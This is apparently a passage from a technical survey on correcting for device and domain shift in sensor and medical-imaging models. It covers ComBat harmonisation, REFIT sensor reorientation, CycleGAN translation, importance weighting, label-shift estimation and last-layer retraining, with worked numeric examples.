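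In Robin and colleagues' version of the piecewise method, the blocks don't overlap, so the corrected signal jumps slightly where one block ends and the next begins. The jumps did not seriously affect the network, but they did affect a more traditional model that computes means and slopes over short segments of the signal. At the chosen block width, that model's error was 55.4 ppb, compared with 26.3 ppb for the network.

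The comparison with transfer learning is not quite equal, because transfer learning also used the true acetone concentration of each transfer mixture. A laboratory that mixes its own gases already knows these concentrations, but a hospital would need a confirmed diagnosis for every image. Standardisation needs no labels, but it does need new or stored readings from the old sensor, taken under exactly the same conditions.

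Direct standardisation is impossible when no samples match between the two sets of measurements. Schauer, Morsch and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Calibration Transfer and Drift Compensation for MOS Gas Sensors*, studied seven sensors from two production batches, calibrated once before and once after a year of use in the field. The second calibration left out two of the gases, so none of its mixtures matched one from the first. At acetone concentrations of up to 300 ppb, uncorrected models had errors of 11 to 17 ppb on their own sensors, 70.5 or 73.7 ppb on the other batch, and 266.9 or 300.1 ppb on their own batch a year later.

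The group then tried orthogonal signal correction, which removes a part of the signal unrelated to the concentration. It reduced the error after the year in the field, in one batch from 300.1 to 119.8 ppb, but increased it between batches, from 70.5 to 108.1 ppb and from 73.7 to 93.1 ppb, which is negative transfer. But Schauer and colleagues fitted the correction only on the old data, so it contained no information about how the new sensors differed. Retraining the acetone model on a tenth of the new calibration data, about 20 labelled mixtures, reduced the error to between 18.9 and 27.0 ppb. In one of the two aged batches, a model trained from scratch on the same mixtures did just as well (26.7 against 27.0 ppb), so starting from the old model gave no benefit there.

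Paired images allow the same approach in pathology, where a laboratory can scan one glass slide on several scanners. In *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, Hou and Huang (2026) used the SCORPION tissue samples, scanned on five scanners, to correct the network's representation of the image instead of the image itself. For one of the two networks they tried, plain regression on paired scans cut the average distance between a new scanner's representation and the reference scanner's from 18.7 to 9.6. When they left the new scanner out of the fitting, the distance fell only to 13.3, and it grew noticeably for about a fifth of the comparisons. A correction learned on some scanners therefore only partly works for another. Hou and Huang also warn that the directions in the representation that they attribute to the scanner may contain biological information, and that a smaller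 distance doesn't prove that the diagnosis is preserved.

### Matching the mean and the spread

Often nobody has paired recordings, only a pile of old readings and a pile of new ones from different people. The usual remedy is to give the new readings the same mean and standard deviation as the old ones:

$$T(r) = \mu_S + \sigma_S\,\frac{r-\mu_T}{\sigma_T} .$$

Suppose a watch computes an activity score, and that among the source wearers the score has mean 10 and standard deviation 2. A replacement watch reads 1.2x + 0.5 when the true score is x. If its wearers are like the old ones, its readings have mean 12.5 and standard deviation 2.4, and the formula gives

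$$T(r) = 10 + 2\cdot\frac{r-12.5}{2.4} = \frac{r-0.5}{1.2},$$

which is exactly the inverse of the sensor's error. It took no labels and no pairs.

Suppose instead that the new wearers truly vary twice as much, with mean 10 and standard deviation 4. Their readings have standard deviation 4.8, which the formula shrinks to 2. Someone whose true score is 18 gets a reading of 22.1, which T converts to 14. T has removed the sensor's error, but it has also halved this person's difference from the average, so a model that raises an alert at 15 would miss them.

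More data would not separate the sensor's gain from the wearers' real spread. The observed spread of 4.8 is the product of the two, and a gain of 1.2 with a real spread of 4 gives the same result as a gain of 2.4 with a real spread of 2. The mean is ambiguous in the same way, since a higher average reading can come from the sensor's offset or from more active people.

Measuring the same thing with both devices separates differences between the sensors from differences between the people wearing them. If the new watch reads 1.2 times as high as the old one and ten people wear both, plotting the new readings against the old gives a line with slope 1.2, apart from noise. This holds however much the ten people differ, because each person's new reading is compared with their own old one. The devices can also be compared without people, as in John and colleagues' shaker test of two activity monitors.

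### People who travel between scanners

Brain imaging has this problem on a large scale. In *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites*, Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues (2019) sent nine healthy men to 12 sites in Japan for a total of 411 scanning sessions. The quantity of interest was functional connectivity, the correlation over time between the activity of two brain regions, for 35,778 pairs of regions. The group combined the travellers' scans with those of patients and volunteers whom the sites had recruited locally, and fitted one regression to everything:

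connectivity = average + scanner effect + recruitment effect + illness effect + person effect + noise.

The same travellers are scanned at every site, so their data contain no recruitment effect and the scanner effect can be estimated separately. The typical size of the scanner effect was 0.041, compared with 0.038 for schizophrenia, 0.033 for depression and 0.027 for differences in which healthy volunteers a site recruited, so a classifier trained on the raw data could easily learn to recognise the hospital instead of the illness.

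The correction subtracts only the scanner effect. It reduced that effect in held-out data by 29%, against 3% for ComBat, a standard method that does not use travellers. The comparison favours the travellers' method, because the same nine men contributed to both halves of the data and the scanner effect was measured as the method's own regression defines it. When Yamashita and colleagues used the corrected data for prediction at other sites, ComBat gave the best predictions for depression and age but made the schizophrenia classifier worse than no correction. Correcting with travellers always improved on the raw data.

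At best, this method removed less than a third of the scanner effect, and its nine subjects were all men aged 24 to 32, so the data can't show how a scanner affects images of older brains. The review *Image harmonization* points out that the travelling-subject model also treats the scanner effect as a shift in the mean and ignores any change in scale. In the watch example, it would correct the shift of 0.5 but not the scale factor of 1.2.

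### ComBat and known differences between people

Sending people to every scanner is expensive, so most studies correct for the differences between people that they know about. ComBat, which researchers in genomics developed to remove differences between laboratory batches, does this for age, sex and similar covariates. For one measurement y, such as the average diffusion of water in one bundle of nerve fibres, taken from person j at site i, the model is

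$$y_{ij} = \alpha + x_{ij}^{\top}\beta + \gamma_i + \delta_i\,\varepsilon_{ij},$$

where α is the overall average, x holds the person's covariates, β is their effect, γ is the site's offset, δ is its scale, and ε is the person's remaining deviation. A "site" can also be a single scanner, and *Fed-ComBat* (2026) replaces the linear covariate effect with a more general function. ComBat estimates α and β from all sites together, takes the residuals, and measures the offset and scale of each site's residuals. Estimates from a small site are noisy, so it pulls the values for each brain region towards the site's average over all regions. The corrected measurement is

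$$y_{ij}^{*} = \alpha + x_{ij}^{\top}\beta + \frac{y_{ij}-\alpha-x_{ij}^{\top}\beta-\gamma_i}{\delta_i}.$$

If one hospital's patients are 20 years older, ComBat subtracts the expected effect of that age gap, removes the remaining difference between hospitals, and then adds the age effect back. It attributes any difference not explained by the variables in x to the scanner.

Jodoin, Edde and colleagues (2025), in *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI*, tested how far ComBat can be trusted. They altered a copy of scans from 441 healthy adults with a known offset, slope and scale, then checked whether ComBat recovered the originals. It needed about 16 to 32 people from the new site for a reasonable correction and improved little beyond 64. When those people's ages spanned only 10 or 20 years, the correction fitted them but often failed on others. The errors levelled off only once the span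 reached about 40 years.

A more basic problem is that ComBat assumes the same β for every scanner. Suppose the true value x of a measurement falls by 1 unit per decade of age. A scanner that reads 1.2x + 0.5 will show it falling by 1.2 units per decade, because the gain also multiplies the effect of age. ComBat rescales only the residuals, so part of the extra slope stays in the data. ComBat therefore only approximately corrects a gain-and-offset error, which matching the mean and spread would correct exactly if the groups were alike. In Jodoin and colleagues' tests, small differences in slope did little harm, but large ones ruined the alignment.

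For a diagnostic model, the most important differences to preserve are those caused by illness. The group fitted ComBat to a site with 100 healthy people, 28 with mild cognitive impairment and 24 with Alzheimer's disease. When they estimated the site's offset and scale from only the healthy people, the patients remained outliers after correction. When they used everyone, the correction squeezed the patients into the normal range, as in the example of the wearers who vary twice as much. Entering the diagnosis in x would preserve the difference between patients and healthy people, but the model is supposed to predict the diagnosis. So ComBat needs no labels for the patients it later corrects, but someone has to find a few dozen people at the new hospital who are known to be healthy.

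Adjusting for covariates can't fix a comparison between groups that don't overlap. If one scanner was used only on children and the other only on pensioners, the data can't separate the effect of age from that of the scanner. *How causal perspectives can inform neuroscience data analysis* (2025) treats this as a failure of identification, meaning that no amount of data of the same kind would separate the two effects. In the multi-site dataset it examines, the sites differed on every demographic variable except the share of boys.

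Ordinary ComBat converts every site's data to match the average of all sites. That average changes whenever a new hospital joins, so the converted data can stop matching the data that a model already in use was trained on. Jodoin and colleagues recommend a pairwise version, which converts each new site's data to match one fixed reference.

### REFIT: undoing a turned or mirrored sensor

Because a gain and an offset can take any value, they can easily absorb real differences between people. Moving a watch to the other wrist, or putting a strap sensor back on in a different orientation, can change the sensor's axes in only a few ways, and Tang's REFIT searches among those. REFIT also needs much less from the user than ComBat does, since it works on unlabelled windows from one person.

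When the device maker already knows what kind of change to expect, REFIT tries every candidate matrix Q and scores how well it brings the user's data into line with the training data:

$$D(Q) = \frac{\lVert Q\tilde\mu-\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2} + \frac{\lVert Q\tilde\Sigma^{a}Q^{\top}-\Sigma^{a}\rVert^2}{\lVert\Sigma^{a}\rVert^2} + \frac{\lVert Q\tilde\Sigma^{\omega}Q^{\top}-\Sigma^{\omega}\rVert^2}{\lVert\Sigma^{\omega}\rVert^2}.$$

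μ is the mean acceleration, which is mostly gravity, and the Σ matrices are the covariances of the accelerometer (a) and the gyroscope (ω), which describe how much each axis varies and which axes vary together. The tilde marks the user's data. If the training mean is (0.8, 0.1, 0.3) g and the user's is (−0.8, 0.1, −0.3) g, a half turn about the y axis makes the first term zero. There are 24 candidates for Q when the box is re-attached and 48 when it changes sides, because mirror images then count too. REFIT chooses the Q with the smallest D without running the network, applies it to the raw signal and then re-estimates the network's normalisation statistics.

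When the kind of change is unknown, REFIT goes through these steps for each sensor:

1. It summarises the user's windows in 45 statistics (means, spreads, typical frequencies and correlations between axes) and computes their distance from the training users' average, dividing each difference by its normal variation. If the distance is no larger than for 90% of the training users, the signal stays as it is.
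2. It splits the windows at random into two halves. On one half it fits the best member of each of six families: rotations, reflections, swapped channels, flipped signs, gains and offsets.
3. It applies each fitted transform to the other half and records what share of the distance disappears. A fall from 8 to 2 counts as 0.75. Then it swaps the halves and averages the two shares.
4. It picks the family with the largest share, or the simplest family if several are within 0.03 of it.
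5. If no family clearly helps, or if the corrected data are still far from those of the training users, it leaves the signal alone. Otherwise it refits the chosen family on all the windows and applies it.

The families are comparable because each is fitted on one half of the data and scored on the other. Six freely adjustable gains will always reduce the distance on the data they were fitted to, partly by fitting noise, but the improvement from fitting noise disappears on the other half. When Tang introduced known changes into recordings of 133 people, REFIT's choice was correct in 75% of cases, counting untouched sensors that it correctly left unchanged. It was least accurate on flipped signs (37%), because a rotation or reflection can also reverse axes.

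The tests of the correction itself assumed that the kind of change was known. These are shares of windows classified correctly, and the rivals are methods that adapt the network or its outputs without labels:

| Test | People | Uncorrected | Best rival | REFIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor on the other side of the body | 62 | 0.442 | 0.503 | 0.705 |
| Wearers re-attached three of nine sensors | 15 | 0.547 | 0.827 | 0.955 |
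| Simulated re-attachment, box orientations | 116 | 0.207 | 0.384 | 0.861 |
| Simulated re-attachment, any angle | 116 | 0.194 | 0.379 | 0.640 |

To test a change of side, Tang trained a network on one arm of some people (the left, for example) and tested it on the other arm of someone else, because no public dataset records the same person before and after the switch. Even the best transform, chosen using labels, reached only 0.751, so much of the remaining error must come from something other than the axes, such as the new wearer and the different things the two hands do.

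REFIT's search also protects against a wrong assumption about the device's axis layout. Four of the five datasets in this test use the same layout, so one fixed pattern of sign changes mirrors them correctly. The fifth uses a different layout, so the fixed pattern flipped the wrong axes and lowered accuracy from the uncorrected model's 0.440 to 0.363. The search, which needs no information about the layout, reached 0.585.

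The re-attachment test is the most realistic of the four. Fifteen people put three of their nine sensors back on without guidance, while the experimenters attached the other six. REFIT rotated the signal of at least one sensor for 13 of them. The competing methods also improved accuracy a lot, since most sensors had hardly moved, but they could not return gravity to the axis it had in the training data. For one person with three rotated sensors, accuracy was 0.586 with updated normalisation statistics alone and 0.993 with REFIT.

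Restricting the candidates matters as much as the search. A rotation cannot make a signal larger or smaller, so an unusually energetic wearer still looks energetic after the correction. Re-attaching a sensor cannot mirror its signal, and when Tang added mirror images to the candidates in the re-attachment test, accuracy fell from 0.955 to 0.862 because some reflections matched the statistics almost as well as the true rotation. However, 24 orientations are too few if the sensor can land at any angle, because even the nearest candidate is typically 42 degrees off.

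### Where REFIT fails

Rearranging a sensor's axes cannot turn thigh movement into wrist movement. Of 1,748 moves to another part of the body, REFIT brought 1.41% to within ten points of the model's normal accuracy, and average accuracy rose from 0.257 to 0.274. The best REFIT can do after such a move is detect the failure and prompt the wearer to put the sensor back. It tries to detect the failure by estimating its own accuracy without labels.

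REFIT also depends on the user's data covering a similar mix of activities to the training data. In one dataset, accuracy was 0.851 with 256 windows drawn at random from a person's recording, but 0.501 with 256 consecutive windows, about 21 minutes of data. Someone who sits at a desk for 21 minutes holds their wrist at one angle, so the average direction of gravity reflects their posture as much as the way they wear the watch. Sensor and wearer are again confounded, this time within a single person's data. All of Tang's datasets consist of scripted activities, so it is unknown how well REFIT works on an ordinary day, most of it spent sitting or lying down. Collecting windows over several days before correcting anything would probably help, but predictions would be poor during those days.

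REFIT can also make mistakes with unusual people. In the simulated tests, it rotated the signals of 18 people whose sensors had not moved, and accuracy fell for nine of them, by 49 points in the worst case. Phones that subtract gravity before reporting acceleration are harder still, because the mean then contains almost no information about orientation. Among 68 people with such data, accuracy was 0.685 after a simulated re-attachment, compared with 0.866 when the sensor had not moved.

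### Translating images with a neural network

Scanners differ in texture, sharpness and noise as well as in brightness, and a gain or a rotation cannot describe all these differences. Developers can instead train a neural network to redraw images from the new scanner in the style of the old one. CycleGAN, a well-known design, does this without paired images. One network translates new images into the old style, and a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the results from real old images. The first network is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. A third network translates the images back, and training penalises any difference between the original image and the version translated there and back.

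The discriminator compares whole collections of images, which causes trouble when the two groups of patients differ. Suppose that half of the old images show a tumour but only a tenth of the new ones do. If the translator preserves the content of every image, only 10% of its output will show tumours, and the discriminator can tell the collections apart by that fact alone. To make them match, the translator would have to draw a tumour into at least 40% of the new images. If the proportions were reversed, it would have to erase tumours. Matching the mean and spread has the same problem, but the translator has far more freedom to remove real differences. The round trip is only a partial safeguard, since the return network can learn to remove what the first one added.

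In practice, training never matches the collections perfectly, and a translator can usually change a colour more easily than it can invent a tumour. The risk therefore depends on how much the patients differ between collections and how flexible the network is. For sensor signals, Lin and Zhan (2025), in *Sensor Drift Compensation in Electronic-Nose-Based Gas Recognition Using Knowledge Distillation*, write that CycleGAN tends to overfit and can overcompensate, losing the variation that distinguishes the classes. They did not test CycleGAN themselves but cite a direct comparison in which it did worse than a linear projection onto features the two domains share.

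Training on paired images doesn't reward a translator for inventing tumours, because each translated image is compared with what the old scanner recorded for the same tissue. But paired images cannot restore detail that the new scanner never captured. If a cell spans ten pixels instead of twenty, several different sharp images are consistent with the blurred one. A translator trained to minimise the average error returns a blend of them, while one trained against a discriminator produces a single plausible sharp image. The sharp image looks more trustworthy to a doctor, although its added detail is a guess. A hospital can reduce this risk by showing its doctors the original image and giving the translated one only to the model. It can also test the translator and the model together on tissue that went through both scanners, checking whether the model reaches the same diagnosis from the translated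 image as from the old scanner's image.

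## Reweighting training examples and input features

Converting the signal doesn't help when the training data includes too few people like the new wearers. If the training volunteers mostly walked briskly and the new wearers mostly walk slowly, the readings are already correct. Developers can instead change how much each training example counts or how much the model relies on each input feature. These options need different data from the target domain and suit different kinds of change.

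| Adjustment | Data needed from the target | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Weight training examples by their input | Unlabelled inputs | Covariate shift |
| Weight training examples by their class | Unlabelled inputs | Label shift |
| Drop or shrink features | Unlabelled inputs | Features that vary with the device and add little to the prediction |
| Give each domain its own copy of every feature | A small labelled set | Concept shift in some of the features |
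| Refit only the last layer | A small labelled set in which the misleading feature does not predict the answer | Features that predicted the answer only in the source data |

### Importance weights

Under covariate shift, a given input has the same answer in both domains and only $P(x)$ differs. Multiplying and dividing by $P_S(x)$ turns the target error into an average over source data:

$$R_T(f)=\sum_{x,y}P_T(x)\,P(y\mid x)\,\ell(f(x),y)=\sum_{x,y}P_S(x)\,\frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}\,P(y\mid x)\,\ell(f(x),y)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_S}\,[\,w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\,].$$

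The importance weight of an input $x$ is $w(x)=P_T(x)/P_S(x)$, its probability in the target domain divided by its probability in the source domain. A source window of a kind that is four times as common in the target therefore counts four times. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) proposed training the model to minimise the weighted error on the labelled source examples.

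Take a watch whose data contain two kinds of walking:

| | Share of training data | Share in use | Error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, brisk walking | 80% | 20% | 5% | 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 |
| Group B, slow walking | 20% | 80% | 20% | 0.8/0.2 = 4 |

The model's error is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8% on the training mixture and 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 20 = 17% in use, although it is no worse on either group. The weighted source error is 0.8 × 0.25 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 × 20, which is also 17%, so the developer can predict the drop without a single target label. (The same trick gives weighted validation scores for choosing between models.)

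Predicting the drop is easier than preventing it. In weighted training, a mistake on a slow window counts sixteen times as much as one on a brisk window. This changes the model only if it has to trade accuracy on one group for accuracy on the other, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. If the model is flexible enough to fit both groups, weighting mostly adds noise.

Nobody knows $w(x)$ in advance for a real signal. One could estimate the two densities and divide, but Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007), in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, call that the naive approach, and errors in the denominator can make it very inaccurate. A common alternative is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it sees $n_S$ source and $n_T$ target windows and outputs $c(x)$, the probability that a window comes from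 the target, then

$$w(x)=\frac{n_S}{n_T}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)} .$$

With 1,000 windows from each domain, the pool contains 800 brisk source windows and 200 brisk target windows. An ideal classifier gives every brisk window c = 0.2, for a weight of 0.25, and every slow window c = 0.8, for a weight of 4. The classifier has to be well calibrated because small errors in c near 1 change the weight greatly. A c of 0.95 gives a weight of 19, while 0.99 gives 99.

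Weighting also has a price in data. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average about as precise as the weighted one:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The weights of the 1,000 source windows sum to 800 × 0.25 + 200 × 4 = 1,000, and their squares sum to 800 × 0.0625 + 200 × 16 = 3,250, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 3,250, or about 308. The 200 slow windows now carry 80% of the total weight, but the model still has only 200 examples of slow walking to learn from.

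### Class weights when the class shares have changed

Under label shift, each class still looks the same but its share of the data has changed, so the right weight for an example of class $y$ is instead $P_T(y)/P_S(y)$. The target shares are unknown without labels, but *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) estimates them from the model's predictions, using the fact that the model confuses the classes at the same rates as before. Epidemiologists had corrected screening test results in a similar way since the 1960s.

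With two classes, let q be the share of sick people in the target. A model with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 flags 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, so the flagged share is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q). If it flags 26% of patients at the new hospital, then

$$q=\frac{0.26-0.1}{0.9-0.1}=0.20 .$$

If 10% of the training patients were sick but 20% of the new patients are, each sick training example gets a weight of 0.2/0.1 = 2 and each healthy one gets 0.8/0.9 = 0.89. The developer can retrain with these weights or, without retraining, adjust the model's output scores for the new proportions.

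For more classes, C is the confusion matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of held-out source examples that belong to class j and are assigned to class i by the model. The vector μ holds the share of target inputs that the model assigns to each class. Then μ = Cw, and solving for w gives all the class weights. Lipton and colleagues train the model on half the source data and measure C on the other half, because confusion rates measured on the training examples would understate the model's errors on new data.

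The estimate becomes noisier as the model gets worse at separating the classes. With 400 target patients, the flagged share of 26% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and dividing by 0.8 raises that to 2.7 points. For a model with sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, the divisor is 0.2 and the standard error is above 10 points. If the model flags the sick and the healthy at the same rate, the divisor is zero and the method fails. Lipton and colleagues therefore leave all the weights at 1 when C is close to non-invertible. They also replace negative estimates with zero, because a negative weight would make training increase the loss on those examples.

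*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) also covers a method that estimates the class shares in the new data from the model's probabilities. It starts with the class shares in the source data, corrects each patient's probability using the current estimate, averages the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. The method treats the model's outputs as true probabilities, so it depends on good calibration. Thiringer and colleagues found that calibration can change with the scanner.

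A new scanner is a more basic problem for this approach. Abdelsamea and colleagues point out that tumours can look different on different scanners, and then the old confusion rates no longer hold. For example, the recall of Han and colleagues' lymph node model fell from 87% to 31% at a second centre, while its specificity was still 91%. There, 49% of the images were malignant, but the model would have flagged only about 20% of all images. Using the old rates, the formula would estimate the malignant share as (0.20 − 0.09)/(0.87 − 0.09), or about 14%. Because this is below the training share of 38%, the developer would have given malignant examples less weight, and the retrained model would probably have missed even more cancers.

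Lipton and colleagues suggest testing the assumption that only the class shares have changed by comparing the reweighted source inputs with the target inputs. If the assumption holds, the two should have the same distribution, apart from sampling noise. A mismatch means something else has changed too.

### Too little overlap and too many features

Importance weights can only rebalance examples in the source data. If a tenth of the new wearers use a walking frame and none of the volunteers did, $P_S(x)$ is zero for the walking-frame users' windows. The weighted source error then leaves those people out, so it can be low even if the model does badly on them.

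Partial overlap also shrinks the effective sample. Napoli and Borin's phone recordings from different body positions have an average separability of 0.912. For two datasets that separable, even perfect weights leave an effective sample of at most about 9% of the source data. In the best case, all the target windows resemble the same 8.8% of the source windows, which get a weight of about 11 while the rest get zero. These limits assume that the shift is purely covariate, but the shift from thigh to upper arm is not.

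Small differences in many features add up to the same problem. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, work out a case in which the d features are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the target mean of each is higher by λ. The effective share of the sample is

$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n}\approx e^{-d\lambda^2}.$$

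When training examples are reweighted to match new data, the effective sample size shrinks as features are added. For independent, normally distributed features whose means each shift by half a standard deviation, it is 78% of the actual sample size with one feature, 8% with ten and 0.03% with 32. With 32 features, a million weighted examples would be about as informative as 335 unweighted ones. In one simulation, only one feature affected the answer, but decision trees trained on a million examples with the exact weights still got worse as irrelevant features were added.

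Real ratios are rarely known exactly, and they can be unbounded. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing theory assumes the ratio is either bounded or known. Developers often flatten the weights by raising them to a power below 1. In the walking example, taking square roots turns 0.25 and 4 into 0.5 and 2. This raises the effective sample size from 308 to 640, but the weighted data become half brisk and half slow, so the predicted error is 12.5% instead of the true 17%.

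A better remedy is to remove features that vary between domains without helping the prediction. Maia Polo and Vicente tested this on ten datasets, most of which they padded with pure noise to reach 32 features. They kept the features that were most informative about the answer in labelled source data, and estimated the weights from those alone. This beat weighting on all the features, and often beat even the true weights by a wide margin. However, the tests favoured the method, because they forced the effective sample size below 1% and kept only the 75 of 7,200 simulations in which the shift had hurt most.

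Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, apply the same idea to neural networks. They first train a network on labelled source data to produce a short representation, then train a classifier on that representation to tell the domains apart, and finally fit the predictor using the resulting weights. On one artificial dataset, accuracy was 91.1% with these weights, 84.8% with the same representation and no weights, and 81.6% with weights estimated from the original inputs.

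The advantage disappeared when the networks started from features learned on a large general image collection. Jiao and colleagues tested this on object photographs from four sources, including a webcam and a digital SLR camera. With images from an online shop as the target, their method scored 85.9%, compared with 95.8% for the source-only model. It also did worse on two of the other three targets, which is negative transfer. The photographs may not satisfy the covariate shift assumption, and good general features may leave little for weights to correct.

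For hand-made features, the developer can check which ones track the device by comparing each feature's distribution on the old and new sensors. Differences between the wearers will also show up, so paired recordings isolate the device's effect better. John and colleagues made this kind of correction when they switched from features of the signal's size to features of its rhythm. Shrinking a feature is a milder option. Many models are trained with a penalty proportional to the square of each coefficient, so if a feature's scale is halved, the model needs twice the coefficient, at four times the penalty, to use it as much as before.

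Some features vary with the device but also help predict the label. The average direction of gravity, for example, depends on how the watch sits on the wrist, but it also helps distinguish postures. Removing it reduces the risk of errors on the new watch but makes the model less accurate on the old one, and the developer can't determine from unlabelled data whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

### A separate copy of each feature for each domain

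With some target labels, a model can learn which features have changed their meaning. Daumé (2009), in *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, does this by copying the features before training an ordinary model. Every input vector x becomes three times as long:

$$\Phi_S(x)=(x,\;x,\;0),\qquad \Phi_T(x)=(x,\;0,\;x).$$

Both domains use the first copy of the features, only source examples fill the second, and only target examples fill the third. On the new device, the model's coefficient for a feature is therefore the sum of its shared and target coefficients. The penalty on large coefficients encourages sharing. If both devices need a coefficient of 1, storing it once in the shared copy adds 1 to the penalty, while storing it separately for each device adds 2. In Daumé's example, the word "the" has the same grammatical role everywhere, but "monitor" is more often a verb in the *Wall Street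 Journal* and a noun in reviews of computer hardware. For a watch, step rhythm might keep its shared coefficient while movement intensity gets a new one.

Daumé tested the method on language tasks such as labelling each word's part of speech. These are error rates in per cent:

| Target | Source-only | Target data only | Both pooled | Copied features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech in biomedical abstracts | 12.02 | 4.15 | 5.43 | 3.61 |
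| Phrases in telephone conversations | 15.90 | 4.15 | 4.50 | 3.51 |
| Phrases in one section of the Brown corpus | 3.57 | 6.59 | 3.14 | 4.89 |

For the biomedical abstracts, the source data contained about 950,000 labelled words and the target training data about 11,000. Training on the pooled source and target data did worse than training on the target data alone, because the source examples dominated.

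On the Brown corpus, a collection of American texts, the method did worse than the source-only model in five of eight sections. In all eight, the source-only model had beaten a model trained on the target data alone. Daumé argues that the domains were already similar, so splitting the features only made the model harder to fit. This suggests using the copies only if a model trained on the target labels alone does better than the source-only model. Checking this requires extra labelled target data for testing.

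Copying the features also assumes that the domains are distinct and have the same features. A sensor that drifts gradually has no clear boundary between old and new, so *Learning Domain-Invariant Subspace using Domain Features and Independence Maximization* (2016) adds features that describe the domain instead of copying the inputs. If the new sensor measures different quantities, filling in the missing features with zeros doesn't work because nothing then links the two domains' features, as *Learning with Augmented Features for Heterogeneous Domain Adaptation* (2012) explains.

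### Networks that fit every training example

Importance weights set how much each training error counts, but a large neural network may finish training with no errors on the source data. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested what the weights do in that case. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, a higher weight on dogs made the network label more images as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of images labeled as dogs no longer depended on the weights. Networks trained with different weights agreed on 82% of test labels, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point. However, the 82% figure compares majority votes over nine runs, which vary less than single runs.

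The reason lies in the usual training loss, cross-entropy. Once an example is on the correct side of the boundary by a margin m, its loss is roughly $e^{-m}$. An importance weight w changes this to

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)},$$

so a weight of 256 has the same effect as moving the example 5.5 units closer to the boundary. Continued training makes all the margins grow, and a fixed 5.5 units matters less and less. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a theoretical account of this fading.

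Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which keeps the network's parameters small, restored some of the effect of weighting the examples. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. But the size of the penalty then controls how strongly the example weights act, and the data don't determine how large it should be. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) show in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that the penalty doesn't help if it is too small to reduce the fit to the training data.

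Discarding examples does change the network's predictions, because it removes points from the training set. In the walking example, the developer would keep all 200 slow windows and only 50 brisk ones to reach the 20/80 mixture. That leaves 250 examples, fewer than the effective sample size of 308 that weighting would give.

One reply to Byrd and Lipton is to change the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) studies losses that fall as an inverse power of the margin $m$, such as $1/m$, instead of exponentially. With $1/m$, doubling every margin halves every example's loss, whatever its weight, so the weights keep the same relative influence however long training continues.

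Another reply is that most networks stop training long before the weights lose their effect. Byrd and Lipton report that one language model, usually fine-tuned for three or four passes, needed more than 100 before its predictions settled. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain the early benefit with a small experiment on handwritten digits. Two classes had 100 examples each and two had ten. With the standard loss, the network separated the two common classes by step 40 but began to tell the two rare ones apart only at step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions at a similar pace and had improved on both common and rare classes by step 70. Their mathematical model reaches the same final solution with and without weights, so in that model the weights change only the order and speed of learning.

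The result of weighting depends on when training stops. Without target labels, a developer cannot directly tell when stopping would be best for the target domain, although weighted validation scores give some guidance.

The evidence on covariate shift is thinner, since Byrd and Lipton varied only class weights. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated their experiment with weights up to 128:1 and found that the effect of weighting faded by about the 230th pass. Vo also tested covariate shift by changing the proportions of cats and dogs within a class called "animals" and of cars and trucks within "vehicles". The networks scored about 50.3% with or without weights, which is no better than guessing between two classes, so the test shows little about whether weights help.

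### Refitting only the last layer

The last layer of a network is small enough that it often can't fit every example perfectly, so reweighting the examples can still change it. It also sets how much the network relies on each feature. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) train a network normally, freeze everything except the last layer, and refit that layer on a small labelled set in which the misleading feature no longer predicts the answer.

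In the tinted camera example, the representation might contain one feature for lesions and another for the tint that most of the diseased training images shared. If half the diseased images and half the healthy ones in the refitting set have the tint, it doesn't help predict disease, so the new last layer gives it a coefficient near zero and relies on the lesions. Kirichenko and colleagues report that refitting the last layer this way matches or beats more elaborate methods on standard tests, and that it takes only minutes on a single graphics processor for large image models. Refitting the last layer on one user's labelled recordings fits a model to that person.

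The labeled images have to cover each combination of diagnosis and device or site. A hospital that has diseased images only from the new camera and healthy ones only from the old can't build such a set, however many images it labels. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes the requirement as a group-balanced subset, so the hospital needs to know the device or site of each image as well as its diagnosis.

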